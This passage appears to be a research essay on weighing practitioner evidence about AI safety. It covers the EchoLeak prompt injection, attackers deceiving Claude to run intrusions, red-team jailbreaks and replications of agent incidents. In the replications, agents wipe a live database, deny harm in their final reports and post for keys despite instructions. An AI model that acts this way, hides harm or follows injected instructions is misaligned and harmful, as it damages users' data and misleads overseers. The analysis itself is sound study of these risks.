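Companies also publish a lot about AI safety that no law requires. Some of it discloses specific flaws, which readers can check against public records. Some consists of statistics from a company's own customers or traffic, which outsiders can rarely check. The rest is general advice, whose reasoning and cited sources readers can check. A single blog post may contain all three as well as advertising.

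### EchoLeak, a flaw with a public record

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explained how an attacker could exploit it through indirect prompt injection, by sending an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's browser would then open the address automatically, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

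Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June with the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

The entry, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), is good evidence because Microsoft assigned the identifier and described the flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, which suggests the company was not trying to play down the problem. In both ratings, the attack is easy and needs no action by the user, but the ratings differ on whether the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and whether an attacker could alter data.

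However, readers can't repeat the attack to check the details, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the vulnerable version disappeared when Microsoft fixed it. The details therefore depend on Aim's account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study from that September, cites Aim for nearly every step, so it doesn't independently confirm that account.

The evidence that nobody was harmed is also indirect. Ravia writes in his summary that Aim was "not aware of any customers being impacted", but later in the post he writes that Microsoft had "confirmed that no customers were affected". The second claim is stronger, and only Microsoft has the logs needed to support it. Finding no evidence of an attack is less reassuring when the attack was designed to leave no sign visible to the victim.

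Aim promoted EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" flaw of its kind. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's post, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right, since removing the click made a familiar attack more dangerous. Ravia had described an attack that criminals could weaponize. Reddy and Gujral went further than the vendor, calling it "the first known case of a prompt injection being weaponized" to take data from a working product, but they also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using it against real victims.

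Aim gained publicity and a chance to sell its own product. Ravia ends by offering a guardrail against this type of attack but gives no test results for it. Microsoft's confirmation makes Aim's report of the flaw credible but doesn't show that the guardrail works. Microsoft gained time to repair Copilot before criminals could read about the flaw, and could tell customers that they didn't need to do anything.

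### Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage

Companies that run AI models can see misuse that nobody else can. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

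The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to attacking.

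Anthropic's most quoted figure is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't explain how it counted a unit of work. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples was between about 86 and 99 percent, so the published range must reflect another measure or include other tasks.

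Claude's share of the work would also be lower if it were measured from the building of the attackers' software. People built that software, and it was the hardest part, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and estimated that it would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

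Anthropic corrected another figure within a day. Its summary post first stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The corrected version gives "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which could be a thousand times slower. Anthropic dated and explained the correction at the bottom of the page. Outsiders had no traffic data they could have used to find the mistake themselves.

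Several security specialists complained that they couldn't check or use the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own logs. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Some critics called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had stepped in. She asked to see prompts, code samples and failures.

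Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. This answers part of the criticism, because some outsiders could search for the same attackers. But those outsiders would have to publish what they found before other readers could benefit. Indicators also wouldn't settle the argument about autonomy, since a network address doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the next step.

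The basic claim that attackers used Claude in real intrusions is fairly credible. Anthropic admitted that the attackers had used deception to get past its safeguards, and it told the authorities and affected organisations, some of which could have contradicted it. It also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, which made the attackers' work harder. The claim about autonomy deserves more caution because it makes Claude look capable, and Anthropic argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Anthropic also wrote that the case probably reflects how other companies' leading models behave, although it could see only how its own were used.

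Some retellings made the claims stronger. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few successes. The headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) used the top of Anthropic's range. The entry in AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* is worded more cautiously, with "reportedly" in its title and the full range in its summary. The 34 reports it links to don't amount to 34 confirmations, because press coverage of a company's announcement mostly repeats or disputes what the company said.

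Anthropic has continued to publish on misuse. An online catalogue of malware research lists 37 labelled groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report, but this count also has no total to compare it with.

### Microsoft's tests of its own products

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's AI products to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. A university would need Microsoft's permission and years of staff time to do the same. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work.

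Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Many academic attacks use a model's internal calculations to find text that makes it misbehave. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Microsoft's testers often succeeded with attacks they made by hand. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests in the text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. In another operation, they combined several handwritten prompt injections to extract private data from a product. Testing the model alone could have missed that weakness.

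Bullwinkel and colleagues support the lesson with an outside study of 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded a detector for fraudulent sites. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that handwritten jailbreaks spread much more widely on forums than machine-generated ones, despite the attention researchers give the latter.

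These lessons help readers decide what to test first, but readers can't calculate failure rates from them, because Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases out of more than 80 operations and don't report how often each type of attack succeeded. Their team only finds weaknesses, and other staff are responsible for fixing them. Readers can try the team's open-source testing tool, PyRIT, on their own products. Microsoft gains users for the tool and a reputation for careful testing.

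That reputation doesn't guarantee a safe product. To explain their method, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the example of a scammer who hides instructions in an email to an AI assistant. Their paper appeared in January 2025, the same month Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. Microsoft's testers understood this kind of attack, but outsiders still found a serious case of it in the company's assistant. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted that assistant by mid-2024.

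### General advice and the 2 percent rule

Even when advice comes without data, readers can often judge it by its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, based *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on discussions with security experts among its members and elsewhere. The guidance applies Willison's "lethal trifecta" to an email agent that reads messages from strangers. The agent's owner can reduce the risk of data theft by letting it write only to approved addresses. Readers can check this reasoning against their own systems.

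The Forum's members also have an interest in how the guidance divides responsibility. It calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and assigns duties to developers, businesses that offer agents, toolmakers and users. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, since users can limit the damage an agent can do by granting it fewer permissions. It also suits developers, who would otherwise have to answer for more of the failures. The Forum acknowledges that approval prompts may create only "the illusion of oversight" if users click through them.

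Numerical advice in vendor guides needs more support than it sometimes gets. In *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on the software company Splunk's website, Bhavsar warns that five checks with 90 percent accuracy would together block 41 percent of legitimate requests. That figure is correct if each check wrongly blocks 10 percent of legitimate requests and their errors are independent. Bhavsar then advises readers to keep the combined false-positive rate "below 2%", but gives no source, experiment or calculation for that number. The questions and answers at the end of the guide repeat the advice as "strictly below 2%", still without a source.

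The target is demanding. If a product runs five independent checks with equal error rates, each may wrongly block only about 0.4 percent of legitimate requests:

1 − 0.98^(1/5) ≈ 0.004

A 2 percent rate of wrongful blocks may also be the wrong target for a particular product. If a shop's assistant receives 10,000 legitimate requests a day, that rate means 200 wrongful blocks a day. The shop might accept that if customers can rephrase their questions, but a hospital might not. The acceptable rate also depends on how many attacks the checks stop and how much harm those attacks would do. A team that decides 2 percent is right for its product can test for it. If a guardrail blocks none of 149 randomly chosen legitimate requests, the team can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 2 percent.

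Bhavsar's method for reaching the target also has a flaw. He recommends running cheap checks first and expensive ones only if a request passes, which saves money on requests that the cheap checks block. But this order doesn't reduce the combined false-positive rate, because a legitimate request still has to pass all five checks.

Bhavsar also says guardrails should finish within 50 to 200 milliseconds, again without citing a source. OpenAI's jailbreak check typically takes 1.5 seconds with its default model, so a developer who followed this rule would have to reject it, no matter how many attacks it caught. The guide ends by inviting readers to try Splunk's monitoring product, so it can bring Splunk customers even if its numbers are wrong. A precise number also makes the guide look more authoritative than advice like "keep false positives low" would.

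### How an explanation became evidence

Claims can also change as vendors repeat them. One example is the "defense effect", OWASP's explanation for why its incident record contains few prompt injections. Other companies soon summarised the argument for their own readers.

| Source | Wording | What the low count means |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine | "the public count understates the risk" | The record is a poor guide to the danger |
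| Invicti, two days after OWASP's list | "low incident counts mean the defenses are working" | The record is evidence of successful defence |
| ReversingLabs, paraphrasing an engineer | "a sign that those defenses are working" | The record is evidence of successful defence |

OWASP believed that companies defend themselves well and used this to explain the low count, whereas Invicti concluded from the low count that the defences work. Invicti's conclusion doesn't follow, because under-recording would also produce a low count. A company with no recorded prompt injections could read Invicti's sentence and decide that its guardrail is effective without ever having tested it.

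Invicti added that the work isn't finished and warned readers not to give prompt injection a lower priority. But it called the low count "a measure of defensive spend", although OWASP had combined votes with incident reports, neither of which measures spending. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, another vendor's guide, wrote that the project's leaders "attribute" the low count to a defense effect, so its readers can tell that this is somebody's explanation.

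Vendors also exaggerated the role of the incident data. In the key takeaways of *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post for the internet company Akamai, Meiri (2026) wrote that OWASP had reordered the risks based on "real-world incident data and production deployment trends". He didn't mention there that the practitioners' vote had three times the weight of the incidents. The takeaways also promote Akamai's own firewall for AI.

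AI tools make it easier to produce such summaries. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation, has published a research note labelled as AI-assisted and not officially reviewed. Without that label, readers might assume from the organisation's name that its experts had approved the contents. Other texts may be partly AI-written without saying so, and readers usually can't tell. A model can restate one vendor's guess in many different wordings, so a reader who finds the same claim on five websites should look for the original data before counting them as five sources.

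### Who pays for shared guidance

Vendors also help fund the guidance they summarise. When OWASP announced its 2026 list to the press, it named F5 and WitnessAI as new Gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new Silver sponsors. The announcement included praise from several vendors and promoted a directory of AI security products. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains an earlier edition of the list and states that the company is a Gold sponsor. Sponsorship links a vendor to a trusted name, and the list of risks gives its sales staff a reason to contact customers.

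Vendors can also emphasise the parts of the guidance that their own products address, though their advice may still be right. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said in OWASP's announcement that the high rank of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that limiting the damage from a fooled model is a question of identity and authorisation.

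There is a good case for accepting vendors' help. They see attacks on many customers, while a university may see none, and their staff can describe problems before anyone has written a paper. They also pay for work that others can use for free. OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of the new list in its first 48 hours. Jason Rebholz, Evoke's chief executive, said OWASP's research was one of the few resources available when he began working on agent security. Without sponsors, small companies might have to buy similar advice or do without it.

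Sponsorship also doesn't seem to have made the list just an advertisement for detectors. OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what it can reach when they do. Developers can often do this by removing permissions, without buying anything. But some sponsors sell tools for controlling agents, so the advice isn't against their interests.

OWASP could test for bias by asking voters where they work and publishing the ranking with and without votes from security vendors' employees. If the order stayed the same, readers would have less reason to worry about the sponsors. If prompt injection fell several places without those votes, readers would know its position depended on people whose employers may sell protection against it, though those people might also have seen more attacks than anyone else.

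## Experiments that rebuild reported incidents

Reports of AI incidents often name a cause, but readers usually can't check it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested reported causes by rebuilding the incidents. They used their system, ROGUE-AI, to make two offline versions of each reported situation, one with the hazard blamed for the incident and one without it. They then gave AI agents the same task in both.

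### How accurate the incident records were

To establish what had happened, the team had AI agents search the web and record 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other AI agents compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a post-mortem, a vendor's confirmation or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 records (66 percent) as written and corrected 76 (30 percent), usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two records conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed. One of the two conflicting records came from a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

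AI agents wrote the records, and Wang and colleagues don't separate the agents' mistakes from the journalists', so their results don't show that 30 percent of news stories about AI incidents contain errors. Confirmation also means only that a record matches its source. If a company leaves a missed warning out of its post-mortem, a record based on that post-mortem still counts as confirmed.

The team then kept the 199 verified incidents in which an agent's own decision caused the harm and which could be rebuilt without training a model. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause. Within each class, they started with the best-sourced incidents, ranking post-mortems first and news stories last. They built 108 replications covering 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 each.

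### From a report to an experiment

Wang and colleagues treat a report as a claim that an agent with a certain task, in an environment with a certain hazard, took an action that caused harm. For each model, they estimate:

effect of the hazard = probability of harm with the hazard − probability of harm without it

If an agent causes harm in 6 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 without it, the hazard raises the rate of harm by an estimated 40 percentage points.

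The version without the hazard is called the matched control. It keeps whatever made the harmful action attractive and removes only the hazard. Without a control, the researchers could blame the hazard for harm that the task alone would have caused. A replication also has to meet five conditions:

- **The agent can reach the hazard.** At least one way of behaving must lead to the harm. The team checks this with a script that acts recklessly and with a model told to be reckless.
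- **The harm needs the hazard.** The same reckless behaviour must cause no harm in the control.
- **The two versions differ only in the hazard.** A program compares their files, tools and prompts.
- **Normal work leads to the hazard.** A model from a different company than the builder's goes through the task as an ordinary agent would.
- **The replication is faithful to the report.** Builders fill gaps with neutral details and may not add rules, pressure or hints.

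If a replication meets the first three conditions, the difference in harm is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication. The last two conditions determine whether the result also applies to the original incident.

After each session, a program inspects the files, database rows, payments or sent messages to check whether harm occurred. The check doesn't use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message. Forum users who paste in an agent's explanation of its mistake are also relying on the agent's own account.

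The team uses Fisher's exact test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose an agent causes harm in all three sessions with the hazard and in none of three without it. If the hazard made no difference, any three of the six sessions would be equally likely to be the harmful ones. There are 20 ways to choose three sessions from six, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 20, or 0.05. The team requires a value below 0.05, so even this result, the strongest possible from these six sessions, would not qualify. They therefore combine the sessions of five models.

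With about a hundred such tests, around five could pass by luck even if no hazard had any effect. The team uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep such false positives to about 5 percent of the results that pass. It ranks the results from the smallest probability to the largest, then multiplies each probability by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If the tenth-smallest of 106 results were 0.004, its corrected value would be about 0.042, and it would still pass.

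### The Replit database

The team's main example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr thought the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the live database while developing the app.

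According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo that contained real data, and Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. A beginner also ran into this arrangement and reported in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's forum, that a user who signed up in the development version appeared in the live database too. Another forum member replied that Replit had no direct way to separate development data from live data and suggested workarounds.

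Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and told users that the company had begun separating the databases. NDTV reported that he also promised a post-mortem. Wang and colleagues cite Masad's post and the AI Incident Database for the facts of the incident.

In the replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function in a demo app during a code freeze. According to a file in the project, preview, testing and production share a database. The automated tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes all 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

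Together, the five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Most of the deletions probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the other three models deleted little or nothing. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in its first 6 sessions or in 60 more, GPT-5.6-sol deleted nothing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three sessions. When the team ran GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the code freeze, and neither deleted anything in three sessions.

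Some models run the tests even when a file in the project shows that the live database is at risk. This finding is more useful than the control result, because tests that run on a temporary database can't wipe the live one, so the team had largely ruled out this harm in the control.

The replication may also differ from what happened at SaaStr. In the screenshots that heise describes, the agent said it had run a command called "db:push" after the database appeared empty, and it didn't mention running tests. The agent's account may be wrong, and there is some support for the team's version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reported that Lemkin later found Replit couldn't guarantee that a unit test would run without deleting a database. The experiment is good evidence that routine work can delete data when a database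 is shared, but it can't show which command deleted Lemkin's data.

There is a strong case for separating the databases, whichever command it was. Replit now gives each published app its own production database, which is similar to the change the researchers made in their control condition.

### How often the harm came back

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89 percent of the 108 replications (96). But they counted a replication as reproduced if even one session with the hazard caused harm, and many of the successes came from later attempts.

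| Result | Replications (of 108) |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, and the difference passes the statistical test | 32 |
| Harm in the main runs, but the difference doesn't pass | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, with no completed control | 2 |
| Harm only in later attempts | 39 |
| No harm in any attempt | 12 |

In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53 percent). AI agents read the transcripts of the other 51 to find out why the harm had not occurred. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, then caused the harm in 23 of these without changes to the set-up. The harm occurred in another 16 after further rounds of changes, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. These later successes show that a model could make the reported mistake, but not that the five main models would make it in the original set-up.

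Each model ran three times in each version of a replication. The table gives the share of sessions that caused harm in the main runs.

| Model | Hazard present | Controls | Hazard present, no attacker | Hazard present, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% |
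| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% |

The models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1 percent of the controls. These are averages, and results differed widely between incidents. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explain 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explain only 2 percent. When the team repeated 15 replications at least 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, the model caused harm every time in several and never in several others. A company therefore learns more by testing its own set-up than by choosing the model with the lowest average.

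A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models on the same 63. It never attempted 30 other replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

Of the 199 eligible incidents, 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration. No attacker was involved in 62 of these, and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data (32 incidents). Typically, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database, or took a drastic step that nobody had to approve.

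By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injections. This difference helps explain why prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's vote but outside the top ten in its incident record. Practitioners who follow security research read about many prompt injections, but most data losses caused by agents involve no attacker.

The true share of harm that involves no attacker may be lower than 62 of 72, because victims may not notice attacks. AI models assigned the labels, so some may also be wrong. Another model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. The six disagreements could change the figure slightly, but most of the incidents would still involve no attacker.

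The replications give OWASP's "defence effect" some support. Twelve of them rebuilt published prompt injections against real products, and the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the models usually ignored it. The team later reran eight of these attacks with some changes. Five of the eight worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, while between zero and four worked on each of the five main models. Newer models seem to resist known attacks better, though attackers can write new ones.

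Wang and colleagues conclude that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is only one percentage point. The conclusion doesn't extend to attacks in general, because malicious tools and packages caused harm in 49 to 73 percent of sessions, the highest rates of any cause. An agent that installs a harmful add-on at the user's request can follow the add-on's instructions without noticing anything suspicious.

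### Warnings and other safeguards

The team also tested what would stop the agents from causing harm. For each model, they chose the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm most often. The models caused harm in 85 to 98 percent of new sessions on these replications. The team then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note after each tool's output | 83–98% |
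| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note said that the tests would drop the production database. The neutral note was just as long, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. The agents seemed to need information about what their next step would do. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had read output that showed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting.

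This is useful for people who build tools for agents. A database tool, for example, could detect that it is connected to a live system and add a warning to its output. Such warnings are less useful against hazards nobody has noticed, because someone has to know about a danger to write a warning. Once SaaStr knew that development and production shared a database, separating them would have been safer than warning the agent.

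Safeguards taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes reduced harm to between 1 and 7 percent of sessions. Tool restrictions, such as lists of permitted actions, were easier to get around than the other main kinds. When the team rewrote harmful actions to get around these restrictions, the models caused harm in 10 to 43 percent of sessions. Tracking where data came from, which is the approach behind trust labels, worked better. It stopped all harm at first, and the rewritten actions succeeded only 3 times in 62 sessions.

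Asking the user for confirmation also stopped all harm, but the user was a program that approved only what the task had asked for. Real users are much less careful, as Anthropic found with its testers, so the replications are a poor guide to how well approval prompts work in practice.

### The Hugging Face agents

The team also rebuilt the first step of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents began to coordinate on a message board. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

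The team calculates that a difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But the test treats the agents as independent, and all 35 had read other agents' posts. One early request could have prompted the rest, so comparing several complete runs of each version would give stronger evidence than counting agents within a run.

In another run, the team told agents not to message other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The instructions in that run also included a sentence about scoring that isn't in the incident reports, so the run isn't a clean test of the rule. No agent obtained a key, and the team didn't try to rebuild the break-in, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. The experiment supports METR's account of how the coordination could start but can't settle the disagreement over why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

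### How far the replications can be trusted

AI agents did much of the building and checking. To see how much the results depended on the builder, the team had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Overall rates of harm were similar: 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the originals. But the two versions gave the same result on whether an incident could be repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The average across many replications is therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

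In a test on 26 replications, the reviewing model and automated checks rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. The checks still let some problems through. Seven replications that reproduced the harm, including 5 that passed the statistical test, lacked a control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard.

Preferring incidents with detailed sources made the replications more accurate but less representative. Large companies and security researchers write most of the detailed reports, so a small firm's incident described only in a forum post was less likely to be rebuilt.

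The harm rates also don't apply directly to products. The team ran Codex and Claude Code through ten replications of destructive actions. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same incident, in which the agent copies empty placeholders for files stored online and then deletes the originals. The same models caused harm about as often in the team's own software, which suggests that its results are similar to those in products, but ten replications are a small sample.

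Even a perfect replication couldn't show how often an incident happens in real use, because the researchers put the hazard in the test themselves. If a model deletes a shared database in half of the test sessions, but only 1 in 1,000 real projects has such a database, the overall rate would be 1 deletion in 2,000 sessions.

A failed replication is also weak evidence against a report. No model reproduced EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, or 11 other incidents, although Microsoft had confirmed EchoLeak. Even if 15 sessions produce no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20 percent. Of the 51 replications that failed at first, 11 needed a product detail missing from the report, such as how the product displays a reply, and 8 of those succeeded once the team added it. Practitioners can make their reports much easier to test by publishing such details.

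### An earlier experiment on forum advice

ROGUE-AI tests whether a reported cause can produce the harm, but not whether people who read such reports go on to build safer products. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016) studied a similar question about Android apps, and Acar, Backes and colleagues described that study in a 2017 magazine article.

The researchers recruited 54 people with Android experience, mostly students, and assigned them in rotation to four groups. One group could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, and another only two books. The fourth could use anything. Everyone had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four programming tasks, such as storing a user's password. Each task had secure and insecure solutions, and the researchers made sure every source contained a secure one. They didn't mention security in the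 instructions, since developers on a deadline often aren't thinking about it.

| Source | Working solutions | Secure solutions among those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |

Acar and colleagues conclude that Stack Overflow helped people write code that worked but was less secure. The Stack Overflow group (14 people) and the documentation group (13) each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with 3 from the documentation group. Forum advice helped people finish tasks they might otherwise have abandoned, but often in an unsafe way, which can be worse than not finishing if the app is released.

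The threads partly explain this. Participants visited 41 relevant threads, 20 of which contained working code. In 10 of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only 3 of the 10 discussed the risk. One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" but still used the code.

Insecure code from the forum also turned up in released apps. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) analysed 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4 percent of them. Of those apps, 97.9 percent, or about 196,000, contained at least one insecure piece. The laboratory study is still better evidence that the source of advice affects security, because the researchers assigned each participant a source.

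Neither study shows that forum advice on AI is equally unsafe. Android had authoritative documentation with secure answers, but some problems with AI agents, such as prompt injection, have no known complete fix.

### What a trial of AI safety advice would need

Two short searches found no similar trial in which human developers received AI safety advice, though one may exist. In the closest match, coding agents received security advice. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, once with a paragraph of standard security requirements in the request and once without.

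Automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications built with the advice, with a similar effect for both tools. But the advice roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications listed. Some of those packages had known flaws, so serious warnings about packages increased, while serious warnings about the agents' own code fell by nearly half. The agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the reported problems, so the experiment is better evidence about scanner warnings than about safety. It also shows that a trial should look for side effects as well as the faults the advice is meant to prevent.

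A trial with people could follow Acar's design. Developers might build a customer-service agent that reads emails and issues refunds. Four groups could each use only one kind of source (forum threads, vendor guides, official documentation or academic papers), and a fifth could use any source. The researchers would assign developers to groups at random, give everyone the same model version, and not mention safety in the instructions. They would then test each finished agent with the same attacks, ordinary hazards and legitimate requests, repeating each test because models don't always behave the same way. The legitimate requests are needed because an agent that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

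The trial would also need far more people than Acar's. Suppose that 50 percent of the agents in one group turn out safe and 70 percent in another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of developers in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

The first two numbers are standard values for the threshold and the chance of detection. Five groups would need about 450 developers, each building one agent, and they would be hard to find. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (2026) describes recruiting software developers for research as "particularly challenging" and reports that results on coding with AI vary significantly with a study's design.

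The testing would be easier to arrange, because Wang and colleagues have publicly released their replications, and running the full set on a model costs between $0.54 and $47. Researchers could adapt some of the replications to the agents that developers build, and include hazards that the advice doesn't mention. Otherwise, an agent might do well just because its developer copied the right answer from a guide, and could still fail when the danger took a different form.

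## How literature reviews admit and grade practitioner sources

Few people have time to read all the posts, papers and experiments on AI safety, so many rely on literature reviews. Reviewers search for studies, select some and summarise them, following inclusion rules they set for what kinds of document count. These rules can exclude practitioners' evidence before anyone has judged whether it is true.

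### Four rules applied to the same incident

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in code. It includes only peer-reviewed papers of at least four pages, from January 2023 to March 2026. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which now covers 274 papers, also includes preprints but excludes "non-technical articles".

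*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to keep agents' plans safe. It set no limit on publication type and selected 38 studies. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the security of systems in which several agents work together. It based its main findings on 115 works that were peer-reviewed or had at least ten citations, and used 82 others more selectively, mostly to point out emerging problems.

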